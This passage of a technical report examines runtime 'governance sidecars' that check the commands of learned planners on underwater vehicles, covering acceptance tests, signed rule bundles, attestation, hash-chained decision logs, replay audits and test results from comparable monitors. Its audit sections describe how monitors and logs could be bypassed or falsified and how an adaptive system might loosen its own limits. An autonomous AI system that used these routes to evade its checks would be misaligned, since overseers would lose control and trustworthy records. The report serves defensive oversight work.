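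An acceptance test can also pass a bad version or reject a good one. For the peg-inserting robot, Qin and colleagues compared each new version with the current one over 30 test attempts each, and accepted the new version only if its average reward was no more than 10% lower. To test this gate, they added random noise to 12 versions. The gate rejected all 12, as was likely given damage that reduced the reward by 16% to 36%. It also rejected 22.5% of the undamaged versions, though some of those may actually have been worse, because ordinary retraining can also reduce performance.

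They also tested automatic rollback, which restored the previous version if performance fell more than 15% below its recent level. It detected nine of the 12 damaged versions and made no false detections. All three misses occurred in one of the four training runs, where the damage lowered performance by no more than 15%. Unlike the gate, rollback acts only after the robot has started using the bad version. Neither measure replaces a test of the rules, because a planner could earn a high reward while proposing more forbidden routes.

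In the robot-arm experiment, rollback succeeded in only 79.8% of the cases where performance deteriorated after activation, so a submerged vehicle still needs its fallback while it changes planners. It also has to carry the old planner, since it cannot download one under water. A count of refusals could trigger the rollback. If the rules or the chart have been updated since the old planner last went to sea, engineers must test it with the updated versions before departure.

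## How can an auditor establish what was enforced and why?

Suppose the survey vehicle returns after 30 days, and a week later the owner of the undersea cable reports damage. An auditor would need to know whether the sidecar carried the approved rules, whether it applied them to every command, and whether the rules were good enough to protect the cable. Each question needs different evidence, because a vehicle can carry the right rules and fail to apply them, or apply them correctly and still hit a cable that is missing from its chart.

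Fasano and Silva want programmes to keep records linking each version of the planner to its training data and test results. They do not specify what the vehicle should record during a voyage, but cloud software and robotics provide some examples to follow.

### From the hazard to the installed rule

The evidence starts ashore with a traceability record, which links each hazard to the requirement, rule and tests that engineers derived from it. For the cable, an illustrative record might contain:

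- **Hazard 7:** The vehicle strikes or snags a cable.
- **Requirement 12:** The vehicle shall not pass unsafely close to a cable or pipeline.
- **Rule 12, revision 41:** Refuse any route within 150 metres of the charted line.
- **Tests 31 and 32:** The sidecar refuses a route at 140 metres and approves one at 160 metres.
- **Approval:** The name of the person who accepted the 150-metre limit, and the date.

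An auditor who starts from the hazards can find a hazard with no rule, or a rule with no test. Starting from the rules can reveal a rule that nobody can justify any more, perhaps because it came from an earlier mission. The revision number shows which version of the rules the tests covered. If revision 42 reduces the minimum distance to 100 metres, the sidecar should approve the route at 140 metres, so the old result of test 31 no longer applies.

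The auditor then has to confirm that the approved file is the one on the vehicle. This can be done with a hash, a short value calculated from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces a 32-byte hash for a file of any size. Changing one character in the file produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. The approving authority signs the hashes with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

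Open Policy Agent, an open-source program that checks requests against written rules, already works this way. It packs rules and their data into a file called a bundle. Open Policy Agent's *Bundles* describes three checks on a signed bundle:

1. The signature matches a public key that an administrator supplied separately.
2. The bundle contains exactly the files on the signed list.
3. The hash of each file matches the signed hash.

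A sidecar's bundle should include the chart, because the 150-metre rule gives no protection if someone moves the cable on the map.

If a new policy bundle fails a check, Open Policy Agent reports the failure and keeps using the bundle it already has. This keeps a web service running, but a UUV could go to sea with the last voyage's rules, so a failed check should stop the launch. Engineers also have to configure the program to require a signature, since otherwise it accepts unsigned bundles. Even then, it doesn't check the signing date, so an old bundle with a valid signature passes. The launch procedure should therefore compare the bundle's revision number with the one approved for the voyage.

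Open Policy Agent currently allows one signature per bundle. Kubewarden, a similar tool for Kubernetes, lets several people sign the same policy, according to SUSE's *Secure supply chain*. A UUV programme could require signatures from both the safety authority and the commander who accepted the limits.

### Checking the software at start-up

A signed rule file is of little use if someone has altered the sidecar that reads it, because the altered sidecar could verify the signature and then approve every command. Engineers can detect such a change through attestation, in which a computer proves what software it has loaded.

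The process begins with a small program in read-only memory. It hashes the next program before starting it, and each program does the same for the next until the chain has covered the operating system, the sidecar and the rule file. A security chip combines the hashes in order. A computer on the pier sends the chip a new random number, and the chip signs the number and the combined hash with a key that never leaves the chip. The computer then compares the combined hash with the approved value. The new random number prevents anyone from reusing an earlier answer.

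Attestation at start-up covers only the software loaded at that time. Malicious code that later exploited a kernel flaw could change the sidecar in memory without affecting the earlier result. Preventing that depends on the separation between the planner and the sidecar. After a restart at sea, no pier computer is available to check the new result, but the separate control board could store the approved value and keep the vehicle in its fallback if the two differ.

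### The decision record

During the voyage, the main evidence is the sidecar's own record of its decisions. Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* lists what that program can store for each decision, including an identifier, the time, the revision of the rules, the input and the result.

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) supports giving robots an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft flight recorder. The box would also store the internal state of the component that checks the robot's actions against ethical rules. That component is the closest equivalent of the sidecar. The paper leaves open what else to record, how often and over what period. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) drafts an open standard for such a recorder. The standard covers sensor data, actuator data and control decisions, so that investigators can examine near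 misses as well as accidents.

A UUV could combine the two models. The illustrative entries in this table describe a refusal on the third morning of the survey, 20 km after the last satellite fix.

| Field | Entry | Use in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | Record 208,443, day 3, 09:54:03 | Reveal missing records and establish the order of events |
| Versions | Rules 41, chart 7, planner 12, sidecar 5 | Compare with the versions approved for the voyage |
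| State estimate | Position, depth, speed, battery charge | Run the check again |
| Uncertainty | Position error up to 100 m | Confirm that the margin allowed for it |
| Proposed command | Hash of the route | Find the full route in a separate file |
| Predicted path | Passes 120 m from the cable area | Compare with the rule's limit |
| Verdict | Refused, required margin 154.5 m | Identify the reason |
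| Fallback | Hold position from 09:54:04 | Compare with the motor and rudder records |

The sidecar repeats its check while the vehicle follows a route, so it might produce one record a second. If each record is two kilobytes, the 3.2-kilobyte route from the earlier example does not fit, but the sidecar can store each route once and put only its hash in the records. If the sidecar changes a command, for example by reducing a speed from 3 m/s to 2 m/s, it should record both values. It should also save each record before releasing the command, so that a crash cannot leave an approved command with no record.

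Any command that reaches the actuators without passing through the sidecar will be missing from these records. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, looked for such commands in the decision logs of 240,000 simulated robot trials, 40,000 of which used their governance layer. In those 40,000, they found no command that had reached the robot without passing both of the layer's checks. Their design gave commands only one path to the robot, so the result confirms that the software followed the design. The simulation could not detect an unintended second path on a real vehicle, such as a forgotten cable.

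To find a bypass, the auditor needs a separate record of what the actuators did. The control board could log the rudder angle and motor speed, and the auditor could search for movements that don't match any approved command or fallback. The clocks used for the two records must agree closely. If the control board's clock is three seconds behind the other, a forbidden turn made two seconds after a refusal appears to come before it.

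The log can also have gaps. Open Policy Agent discards records that exceed a configured rate, and administrators can write rules that discard others. One example in its documentation discards approved requests and keeps refused ones. A UUV programme should not do this, because false admissions are approvals and would go unrecorded. If the sidecar numbers each record before anything can discard it, an auditor can tell which records are missing.

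The programme also has to decide what happens if the sidecar can no longer save records. Refusing all further commands would let a broken storage device end the voyage, while continuing would leave the rest of the voyage unrecorded. An owner might let an unarmed survey vehicle continue on a route the sidecar has already approved, but an armed vehicle should lose its permission to engage.

### Hash chains

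Someone with access to the stored log could change a record after the event. A hash chain makes this detectable by including the previous hash in each new one:

**hₙ = H( rₙ ‖ hₙ₋₁ )**

Here rₙ is record number n, hₙ is its hash, H is the hash function, and ‖ means "followed by". If someone changes the verdict in record 208,443 from "refused" to "approved", that record's hash changes, and so does every later hash, because each hash depends on the one before it. Deleting, adding or reordering records has the same effect.

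However, a person who controls the computer can change a record and then recalculate all the later hashes, which takes minutes at most. The new chain is consistent, so the auditor cannot tell that it was altered. Cutting off the end of the log also leaves a consistent chain. To detect either change, the auditor needs a copy of a later hash, stored where this person could not reach it. A copy on the control board would expose changes made by software on the sidecar's computer, but someone who had the whole vehicle in a workshop might alter both copies.

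A hash chain also cannot show that a record was true when the sidecar made it. If faulty software recorded a refusal but released the command anyway, the chain would preserve the false record.

### Replaying decisions

The auditor can test the verdicts by running the same version of the sidecar ashore with the recorded inputs. If the program is deterministic, the same inputs should produce the same verdicts. A 30-day voyage with one decision a second produces 2,592,000 decisions. If each takes 100 milliseconds, one computer can replay them all in three days.

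Replay works only if the log contains everything that affected the decision. A sidecar that simulates routes in random currents has to save the starting value of its random number generator. One that limits sonar pulses has to save the number sent so far. For replay, Open Policy Agent can store the results of functions whose answers may change between calls, such as requests to a web server. It omits these results if they would make a record too large, and the replay may then give a different answer. It can also erase sensitive values from the log and note which ones it erased, but the auditor cannot repeat a check that used them.

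Timing can also change the verdict. The sidecar refuses a route if the check doesn't finish in time, but a faster computer ashore might finish the same check and approve the route. The record therefore has to show that time ran out. Processors may also round numbers differently, which matters when a route passes within centimetres of a limit. Auditors can avoid these rounding differences by using the same model of computer as the vehicle.

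If the sidecar approved a route at sea but refuses it in replay, the vehicle may have run different software, had a memory fault or failed to record an input. Someone may also have altered the log. The hash chain and the attestation result help the auditor narrow down the cause. If the verdicts match, the sidecar processed the recorded inputs as its software specified, but a programming error would produce the same wrong verdict both times.

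### Sending evidence from under water

At one two-kilobyte record a second, the log reaches about 5.2 GB in 30 days. A cheap memory card can hold that much, but an acoustic link is too slow to send it. At 1,000 bits a second without interruption, the transfer would take 480 days. Sending a 32-byte hash every hour totals only about 23 kB for the whole voyage.

| Data sent | Total over 30 days | Sending time at 1,000 bits/s | Evidence if the vehicle is lost |
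|---|---|---|---|
| Full log | 5.2 GB | 480 days | All decisions received before the loss |
| Hash every hour | 23 kB | 3 minutes | None about any decision |
| Hash and 32-byte summary every hour | 46 kB | 6 minutes | Hourly position, number of refusals, latest fallback |
| Hash every day | 960 bytes | 8 seconds | None about any decision |

The table leaves out the signature each message would need to stop an adversary from sending false hashes. A 64-byte signature raises the total for hourly hashes from 23 kB to about 69 kB.

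If the vehicle returns, the auditor recalculates the hash chain from the stored log and compares it with the hashes received ashore. If they match, nobody has changed the records since the vehicle sent those hashes, though someone could have changed a record in the hour before its hash went out. If the hash for hour 57 matches but the hash for hour 58 doesn't, the first change is among the 3,600 records between them. Losing a few messages does little harm, because each hash depends on all the earlier records, so the next one to arrive covers the gap.

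If the vehicle does not return, the hashes are almost useless, because nobody can reconstruct the records from them. The auditor cannot find out which route the sidecar last approved or whether a fallback started. A short summary sent with each hash would preserve a little of this information. The vehicle could also carry the log in a small capsule that floats to the surface if the vehicle sinks. The log would need encryption, because anyone who found the capsule could otherwise read the positions of secret cables.

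Others can also hear every acoustic message. An adversary with several underwater microphones can locate its source by comparing when the sound reaches each one, without decoding the message. Hourly messages over 30 days would reveal up to 720 positions, one for every 7.2 km of travel at 2 m/s. Fasano and Silva note that undersea missions often require the vehicle to avoid detection, so some programmes could not accept this exposure.

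Such a vehicle could send its hashes by satellite when it surfaces for a position fix. Ships and aircraft may already detect it at the surface, so a short radio message adds less risk there than an acoustic one does at depth. In the earlier example, the vehicle surfaces after about 40 km, which takes five and a half hours at 2 m/s, so up to five and a half hours of records would depend on the control board's copy of the hash. A vehicle that cannot surface has to rely on that copy for the whole voyage.

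### Scoring an audit trail

In *EmbodiedGovBench*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how well a robot's records support an audit. Their benchmark covers seven aspects of governance, including unauthorised actions, recovery from failures and audit completeness. For each scenario, it specifies which links the record must contain, such as the link from an action to the permission check that allowed it. A complete record gets an audit score of 1. Other measures count missing links and test whether the record identifies who authorised an action and where a failure began.

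In one example, a kitchen robot has to fetch a mug that it cannot see and that might be in a cabinet it may open only with a supervisor's approval. One robot opens the cabinet without asking and gets an audit score of 0.6, because its record contains no decision about permission. Another asks, receives approval after 1.2 seconds and scores 1. Both complete the task, so a test that measured only task success would rate them equally.

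Qin and colleagues then ran four planners through 125 simulated household scenarios. The table shows the results for the 25 scenarios that tested unauthorised actions. Two of the planners imitate published robot systems, SayCan and Code as Policies.

| Planner | Unauthorised action rate | Audit completeness | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a governance layer | 0% | 1.000 | 84% |
| SayCan style | 4.7% | 0 | 100% |
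| Code as Policies style | 34.1% | 0 | 100% |
| Task success only | 34.1% | 0 | 100% |

The SayCan-style planner rarely took a forbidden action, because it avoided actions it had not been trained to perform. It still scored zero for audit completeness because it did not record decisions about whether actions were permitted. An operator could not have told from its records whether it had followed a rule or had not needed the forbidden action.

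The contrast between 1.000 and zero mostly reflects the design, because Qin and colleagues gave only the governed planner a component that records its decisions. About a fifth of the scenarios also contained a deliberate difficulty, and one of the three kinds was a gap in the log. Since the average was exactly 1.000, either no such gap occurred in these 25 scenarios or the score did not reflect it.

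The benchmark also relies on its developers' own list of correct answers, and they acknowledge nobody has shown that a high score predicts better governance in real use. For a UUV, a more demanding test would have one team secretly delete records, replace the rule file, send a command bypassing the sidecar and falsify a position. A second team would try to find each fault from the evidence. The share of faults it found would measure whether the records were useful to an auditor as well as complete.

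### Whether the rules were right

In the case of the damaged cable, every check might pass, confirming that the vehicle carried revision 41, the hashes match, the replay gives the same verdicts, and no approved route came within 150 metres of the charted line. The vehicle could still have damaged the cable if the chart was wrong, or if it dropped a sensor there and no rule covered dropping things. An auditor cannot find a missing rule from the log, because the sidecar approves anything that no rule forbids, and so does the replay.

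A false sensor reading is just as hard to find. If the navigation system was wrong by 400 metres, the sidecar recorded the wrong position, and the replay uses that same position. The auditor needs evidence from outside the decision process. The vehicle's sonar images might show the cable where the chart shows bare seabed, or the owner's inspection might show when the damage occurred.

A satellite fix can also expose earlier errors. Suppose the vehicle surfaces after 40 km and the fix places it 350 metres from its estimated position, although the sidecar had assumed an error of at most 200 metres. Every approval since the previous fix is in doubt. The auditor can estimate the true track by spreading the correction over the 40 km, then replay the decisions with the corrected positions. Any approved route that the sidecar refuses in the replay may have been a false admission. The same method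 works with a corrected chart.

Refusals are also evidence about the rules. If one rule causes 400 refusals in a voyage and 380 of them occur near the same headland, the chart may contain an error there, the margin may be too wide, or the planner may have learned a bad habit. A rule that has caused no refusals in ten voyages may be unnecessary, or it may depend on a signal that never reaches the sidecar. Engineers can check whether the rule works by sending the sidecar a command that breaks it.

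Reviewers should also examine near misses among the approved commands. A programme might define a near miss as an approved route on which the vehicle used more than 80% of its safety margin. With a margin of 154.5 metres, that means coming within 30.9 metres of the boundary. Several near misses in the same current would suggest that the sidecar's model underestimates drift, even if no vehicle has broken a rule.

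Qin and colleagues propose using such records to revise policies and suggest that thresholds could adapt during operation. A governance sidecar can recalculate a margin at sea with an approved formula, but it should not loosen the rule itself. A long series of safe passages might lead an adaptive system to allow closer ones until there is a collision. Refused routes are also weak evidence for loosening a rule, because nobody knows what would have happened if the vehicle had followed them. Changes to a rule should go back to the people who approved the original limit, and engineers should add the reason to the traceability record.

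Engineers can first try a proposed rule on old logs to see which past decisions it would have changed. They can then run it on a voyage in a mode that only records its verdicts, while the approved rules remain in force. *Kubewarden is expanding into runtime security* (Čermák and Krug, 2026) describes a similar monitor mode in two new tools, which report violations without blocking them. The tools can also propose a list of permitted actions based on what a program normally does. On a UUV, that list would include any harmful behaviour the planner already had, such as travelling one metre above the coral, so a person would have to check each entry against the hazards before approving it.

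## How have comparable monitors performed in tests and in service?

There appears to be no published test of a governance sidecar on an unmanned vehicle, and Fasano and Silva report none. A classified programme could have tried something similar. The nearest evidence comes from simulated cars and robots, small drones, neural networks that steer aircraft, and a safety system on the F-16 fighter. None of these cases combines a learned mission planner, mission rules and a separate container.

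### Mission rules in simulated driving

The sidecar's main task is to refuse mission commands that break a rule. The closest test of this task used a simulated car. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) placed a monitor between the car and its mission planner. The car had to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted zones and reach its goal within its fuel budget.

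Before each command took effect, the monitor predicted the car's next few steps. It checked that the car would stay far enough from other vehicles and the road edge, and that it could still complete the mission within the rules. If any predicted step failed either check, the car stayed in its lane and slowed down instead. The second check also enforces positive requirements, such as passing every checkpoint, which a governance sidecar would not do.

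Tsai and Hariri then made the planner issue faulty commands. Some skipped a checkpoint, some led into a restricted zone, and others delayed the car until it could no longer finish. They compared six arrangements, running each 108 times with the same schedule of faults.

| Arrangement | Mission success | Mission faults detected | Restricted-zone violations | Fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
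| No monitor | 44% | 0% | 31% | 0 |
| Mission rules, present state only | 44% | 41% | 29% | 30.3 |
| Driving safety, with prediction | 48% | 0% | 31% | 2.8 |
| Collision avoidance (ORCA) | 40% | 0% | 41% | 49.6 |
| Simplex, driving safety | 44% | 0% | 31% | 1.4 |
| Mission rules and driving safety, with prediction | 73% | 59% | 15% | 5.4 |

The three driving-safety monitors detected no mission faults because they had no mission rules to check. They would therefore miss a car that keeps a safe distance from all traffic but drives into a restricted zone. Likewise, a UUV's collision avoidance system would do nothing to protect a cable area.

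The monitor in the second row checked the mission rules against only the car's present state. It detected 41% of the faults, but the car succeeded no more often than it did without a monitor, because the monitor usually intervened too late. This result supports using prediction in the sidecar's admission test.

With ORCA, a method for steering around moving obstacles, the car entered restricted zones in 41% of runs. The difference from 31% could be chance, since each figure has a 95% margin of error of nine percentage points. But swerving to avoid traffic can take a car into a restricted zone, and a UUV avoiding a ship could likewise enter a cable area. The sidecar should therefore check avoidance manoeuvres as well as the planner's routes.

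Even with the best monitor, the car entered a restricted zone in 15% of runs, or about 16 of 108. Tsai and Hariri also varied how far ahead the monitor predicted, from one step to eight. Mission success rose from 52% with one step to 72% with four, then barely changed. The rate of zone violations was 15% at every setting, possibly because the faults often began close to a boundary.

These percentages are less certain than 108 runs would suggest. The runs used only three checkpoint layouts and three random seeds, so many were probably similar. The experiment also did not vary the car's position error. On a long voyage, position error accounts for most of a UUV's safety margin.

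### False admissions and false refusals

Tsai and Hariri measured false refusals by running the monitor with only acceptable commands and counting how many it refused. The rate was 1% when the monitor predicted one step ahead, 2% for two steps, 8% for four, 11% for six and 2% for eight. They recommend four steps as the best compromise. At 8%, a monitor would refuse about four of the 50 acceptable routes a UUV planner might propose on a voyage.

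They explain the false refusals as a side effect of detecting problems early, but the drop at eight steps does not fit that explanation. The drop might be due to chance, because all the mission success rates in this test are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests as few as six runs per setting.

In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin and colleagues tested their governance layer in 1,000 simulated trials of a robot arm on a mobile base. The layer blocked 490 of 507 unauthorised actions, such as entering a forbidden zone or handling a restricted object, and none of the 493 authorised ones. The 17 unauthorised actions it allowed depended on context, as when the robot had permission for an action but not in its current environment. A fixed list of rules that took less account of context stopped about 60% of unauthorised actions.

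The absence of false refusals in the simulation is weak evidence of how a sidecar would perform on a UUV, because every simulated action came with an accurate description of its permissions and risks, which left no borderline cases. Qin and colleagues expect false refusals in real use. When the vehicle's position is uncertain, a sidecar will have to judge many borderline routes.

The governance layer did worse once an action was under way. In trials where a violation began after approval, it detected 61.3% of violations overall. It detected 73.5% of excessive speeds, 50.3% of zone violations and 24.8% of cases in which a person came too close.

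These detection rates mostly reflect settings that Qin and colleagues chose. In their simulation, each environment has a preset sensitivity, and the layer detects a violation with roughly that probability. When they raised the sensitivity to its maximum in every environment, detection reached 96.4%. They expect higher sensitivity to cause more false alarms but report no false-alarm rate, so a designer cannot tell how many more to expect. They also selected the robot's actions at random instead of using a planner, learned or otherwise. The simulation tested whether the layer's rules worked together, but not how well real sensors would detect a violation.

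Speed was not a problem in either study. The driving monitor needed 80 microseconds per step. The robot's governance layer checked 99% of actions in less than a microsecond, although Qin and colleagues estimate that sending messages between programs on a real robot would add 100 to 500 microseconds. A UUV's sidecar would probably need longer because it has to check whole routes against a chart.

### Failures after the fallback starts

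A mission can fail even when the monitor correctly blocks a command. Tsai and Hariri examined 30 failed runs and found that the fallback had started in every one. They classed 24 as driving-safety failures and six as restricted-zone violations. Traffic was dense in 21 of the 30. The fallback slows the car in its lane, which does not take it out of a restricted zone and may not prevent a collision in heavy traffic.

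The paper attributes most of the remaining failures to the weak fallback rather than poor detection. This is only partly convincing, because the monitor detected the mission fault late or not at all in nine of the 30 runs, and a better fallback might not have saved those runs.

About 16 runs with the monitor entered a restricted zone, but the failure analysis lists only six such runs. The experiment may have classed the rest as driving-safety failures, or it may have counted some of them as successes. If it counted some as successes, the 73% success rate includes missions that broke a rule, which would be unacceptable for a governance sidecar.

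The robot simulation included failures such as a dropped grasp, a blocked path or a task that ran out of time. The robot recovered from 90.7% of them with the full governance layer and 33.4% without it. Returning to an earlier safe state worked only 53.3% of the time, partly because some actions cannot be reversed. Qin and colleagues had set the chance of success for each attempt in advance, at 88% to 92% for reversible actions. For a UUV, the nearest equivalent to returning to a safe state is retreating along its earlier path, which also cannot undo every action, such as dropping a sensor on a cable.

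An illustrative calculation shows how much the fallback matters. Suppose a sidecar refuses 99% of forbidden commands, and the fallback then keeps the vehicle within the rules 90% of the time. If every admitted forbidden command causes a violation, the chance of one is:

**1% + (99% × 10%) = 10.9%**

Almost all of that risk comes from the fallback. Halving the false-admission rate would lower the total only to about 10.4%, while halving the fallback's failure rate would lower it to about 6%. A UUV programme should therefore measure how often the vehicle stays within every rule after a refusal, as well as how often the sidecar refuses correctly.

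### Monitors around learned components

The planner in the main driving test followed rules written by programmers. In a smaller pilot, Tsai and Hariri replaced it with a neural network, already trained on highway driving, that chose when to change lane or speed. They ran each arrangement 36 times.

The network completed 28% of its missions with no monitor, 25% with a Simplex monitor of driving safety, and 75% with the mission-level monitor. The rule-based planner also succeeded in 75% of its runs with the mission-level monitor. This is some evidence for Fasano and Silva's claim that the sidecar can stay the same when the planner changes.

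This evidence is weak, however. The margin of error on each 75% is 14 percentage points, so the test could have missed a sizeable difference between the two planners. The network was trained on ordinary highway driving and was not retrained for the missions. The mission-level monitor also did little to keep this network out of restricted zones. The car entered a restricted zone in about six of 36 runs with that monitor and about eight with the Simplex monitor, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

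Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, built monitors for a neural network that helps an aircraft taxi. The network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line, and the steering follows this estimate (Cofer, 2020, *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*). Three monitors estimate the same distance in other ways. One uses satellite navigation, one uses conventional image processing, and one adds up measurements of acceleration.

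The system relies on whichever monitor has the highest confidence. If the aircraft is likely to stray too far from the line, the system slows or stops it. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway. A UUV's sidecar could also order a lower speed as a first response when the position is uncertain, if the current is weak.

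To test the system, the team deliberately trained the network badly. One version was trained only on morning images and tested at four in the afternoon. Another was trained only on afternoon images and tested at noon. The monitor intervened in both cases. Cofer states that the architecture kept the aircraft safe despite the defects, but he doesn't report the number of trials or the rate of unnecessary stops, so the demonstrations don't establish how reliable the design is.

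A retrained UUV planner could have a similar defect if, for example, all its new training data came from calm water. But the sidecar's task would be harder than that of the taxiing monitors in the Collins system, which use satellite navigation when they can, then the camera, and acceleration alone only if both are unavailable. A submerged UUV would have to rely on acceleration for much of its voyage, supported by sonar where the seabed is close enough.

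Cofer also asks whether engineers can always make the monitor and fallback easier to verify than the learned component. That seems achievable for taxiing, where the monitor estimates one distance and the fallback is to stop. It is less clearly achievable for a UUV, whose sidecar needs charts, predictions of currents and a fallback for each part of the voyage.

*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a later Collins project in which a neural network plans a route around another aircraft while a conventional backup planner prepares a second route. A monitor predicts where both routes would lead, compares them with the other aircraft's likely path, and selects one. Like the sidecar's admission test, the monitor checks the fallback before the vehicle needs it.

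The team tested this system with an intentionally defective network and with a moving patch of bad weather, but Cofer gives no success rates. A separate mathematical analysis showed that a Boeing collision-avoidance network did not turn away from an approaching aircraft already at the minimum distance, a fault that ordinary testing might have missed.

### Flights and operational service

NASA has tested the equivalent of a restricted-area rule on a real drone. In *Independent Configurable Architecture for Reliable Operation of Unmanned Systems*, Balachandran, Muñoz and colleagues describe ICAROUS-2, software that monitors no-fly zones, other aircraft and departures from the flight plan. When it detects a conflict, it ignores the mission software, steers the drone clear and then lets the mission resume.

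For one flight, the engineers marked two road intersections at NASA's Langley Research Center as no-fly zones and deliberately planned a route through both. ICAROUS-2 detected each conflict and sent the drone around the intersection. This resembles the example of the survey vehicle and the cable area. However, ICAROUS-2 finds a new route itself, while the sidecar would refuse the original route and start a fallback.

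Two correct responses are too few to estimate reliability, since a system that failed 77% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting both right. Balachandran and colleagues report no false alarms, but do not say how many would have occurred on flights near zones that the drone was not going to enter.

The method behind the zone check has stronger support. The software draws an imaginary line outward from the drone's position and counts how often the line crosses the zone's boundary. An odd number means the drone is inside. NASA researchers have formally verified the algorithms for this check, so testers can concentrate on whether the assumptions about the drone and its surroundings are realistic. A UUV programme could use the same geometry.

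ICAROUS-2's simplest manoeuvres prevent one particular conflict but may not prevent another that occurs at the same time, which matters for a sidecar with many rules. In the traffic tests, the drone avoided another vehicle by treating a cylinder with a 12-metre radius as its protected space. The engineers assigned moving vehicles different heights so that a mistake would not cause a collision.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground, has the longest service record. It continually predicts the aircraft's escape path, compares it with a terrain map, and pulls the aircraft up if the pilot has waited almost too long. The F-16 that recovered after its student pilot lost consciousness in 2016 had this system.

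The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, and Hook and Skoog earlier reported nine lives saved. The counts probably differ because they date from different years.

These saves are better evidence of practical value than any of the simulations, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of times the system should have acted and did not. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying an aircraft into the ground while still in control of it. The Air Force Research Laboratory, a developer of the system, estimates that it can prevent 98% of such deaths, but the count of saves alone cannot confirm this.

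The record also lacks a figure for false refusals, here meaning pull-ups the pilot did not need, although Air Combat Command, the part of the US Air Force responsible for its fighters, requires the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. Fighter pilots often have to fly low, and a system that intervened too early would interfere with the mission, as a sidecar with excessive margins would on a UUV.

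Auto GCAS has an easier task than the sidecar. It enforces one rule, it has one main fallback, and the ground does not move. It also supervises a trained pilot who rarely flies towards the ground, whereas a faulty planner might propose forbidden routes repeatedly. Even so, it took decades to reach service. Hook and Skoog date the start of the research to the mid-1980s and its completion to 2011. The US Air Force installed the system on its F-16s in 2014 and 2015, and on the F-35 in late 2019.

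The researchers later extended the method to small drones, with separate monitors for terrain, airspace boundaries and forced landings. They added "rules of behavior" to decide when safety takes priority over the mission, and protecting people over protecting the aircraft. According to Hook and Skoog, ASTM set up the working group behind F3269 to turn this architecture into a standard. F3269, the closest engineering standard to the sidecar, therefore grew out of a system with a service record, but that record covers only the original task of avoiding the ground.

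### Comparison with the proposed sidecar

The last row of the table describes Fasano and Silva's design. The earlier drone experiments with containers and with the seL4 kernel are not in the table, but they provide better evidence on separation than any system in it.

| System | Learned planner | Rules enforced | Separation from the planner | Simulation or real vehicle | False refusals reported |
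|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsai and Hariri, main test | No | Mission rules and driving safety | Separate function, isolation not tested | Simulation | Yes, 1% to 11% |
| Tsai and Hariri, pilot | Learned driving controller | Mission rules and driving safety | Same as main test | Simulation | No |
| Qin and colleagues | No, random actions | Permissions, zones and physical safety | Separate software layer, isolation not tested | Simulation | Yes, none in 493 authorised actions |
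| ICAROUS-2 | No | No-fly zones, traffic and flight plan | Separate programs that share a message system | Real drone | No |
| Collins taxiing system | Learned position estimate, no learned planner | Vehicle safety | Separate monitors, isolation not tested | Demonstration, vehicle not specified | No |
| Collins collision avoidance | Yes, for avoidance routes | Vehicle safety | Separate monitor and backup planner, isolation not tested | Demonstration with a test aircraft named, setting not specified | No |
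| Auto GCAS | No, human pilot | Vehicle safety | Independent of the pilot's decisions | Real aircraft in service | No |
| Proposed sidecar | Yes | Mission, legal and safety rules | Separate container | Neither | No |

The systems with the best evidence from real vehicles have no learned planner. In the tests that involve learned components, the monitor either enforces only vehicle safety or runs in simulation. False-refusal rates come only from the two simulations, and neither includes the navigation errors that would cause many of a UUV's false refusals.

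### Untested parts of the proposal

None of these experiments tested whether a planner in one container could bypass a sidecar in another. The ContainerDrone and CASE experiments did not test this either, because neither ran its monitor in a container. A programme that chose ordinary containers could not treat either result as a test of its own design.

The tests also left out underwater conditions such as days without a satellite fix, an outdated seabed chart, and a fallback in a strong current. The error rates from the simulations therefore cannot predict a sidecar's error rates at sea.

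The evidence on retraining a planner under an unchanged sidecar is only indirect. The driving pilot study tested one monitor with two different planners, and other simulations covered upgrades to parts of a robot under a fixed set of rules. But no comparable test has covered several generations of a learned mission planner, each of which might expose a new weakness in the same sidecar.

There is even less evidence for the legal and organisational parts. None of the monitors enforced rules of engagement, and none came from a contractor whose only job was to write the constraints. Fasano and Silva call for more research on who should have authority over an independently developed sidecar, who would be liable for its mistakes, and who would own its data. They did not measure cost, so a programme manager cannot yet compare the price of a separate sidecar with the cost of the recertification it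 might save.

Engineers could run a first technical test in a UUV simulator, without a new vehicle. They could feed faulty commands to a planner, as Tsai and Hariri did with the car, and add realistic errors in position and current. If the sidecar refused all of 300 independent forbidden commands, its false-admission rate would be at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. A separate set of 300 acceptable commands would give a useful estimate of the false-refusal rate. If the sidecar refused 24 of them, for example, the estimate would be 8%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points.

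The same team could then move the sidecar and planner into containers on the vehicle's own computer and have testers try to reach the actuators from inside the planner's container. A short sea trial could use an imaginary cable area in open water, where a false admission would do no damage. The team could then install a retrained planner, leave the sidecar unchanged and repeat the measurements.
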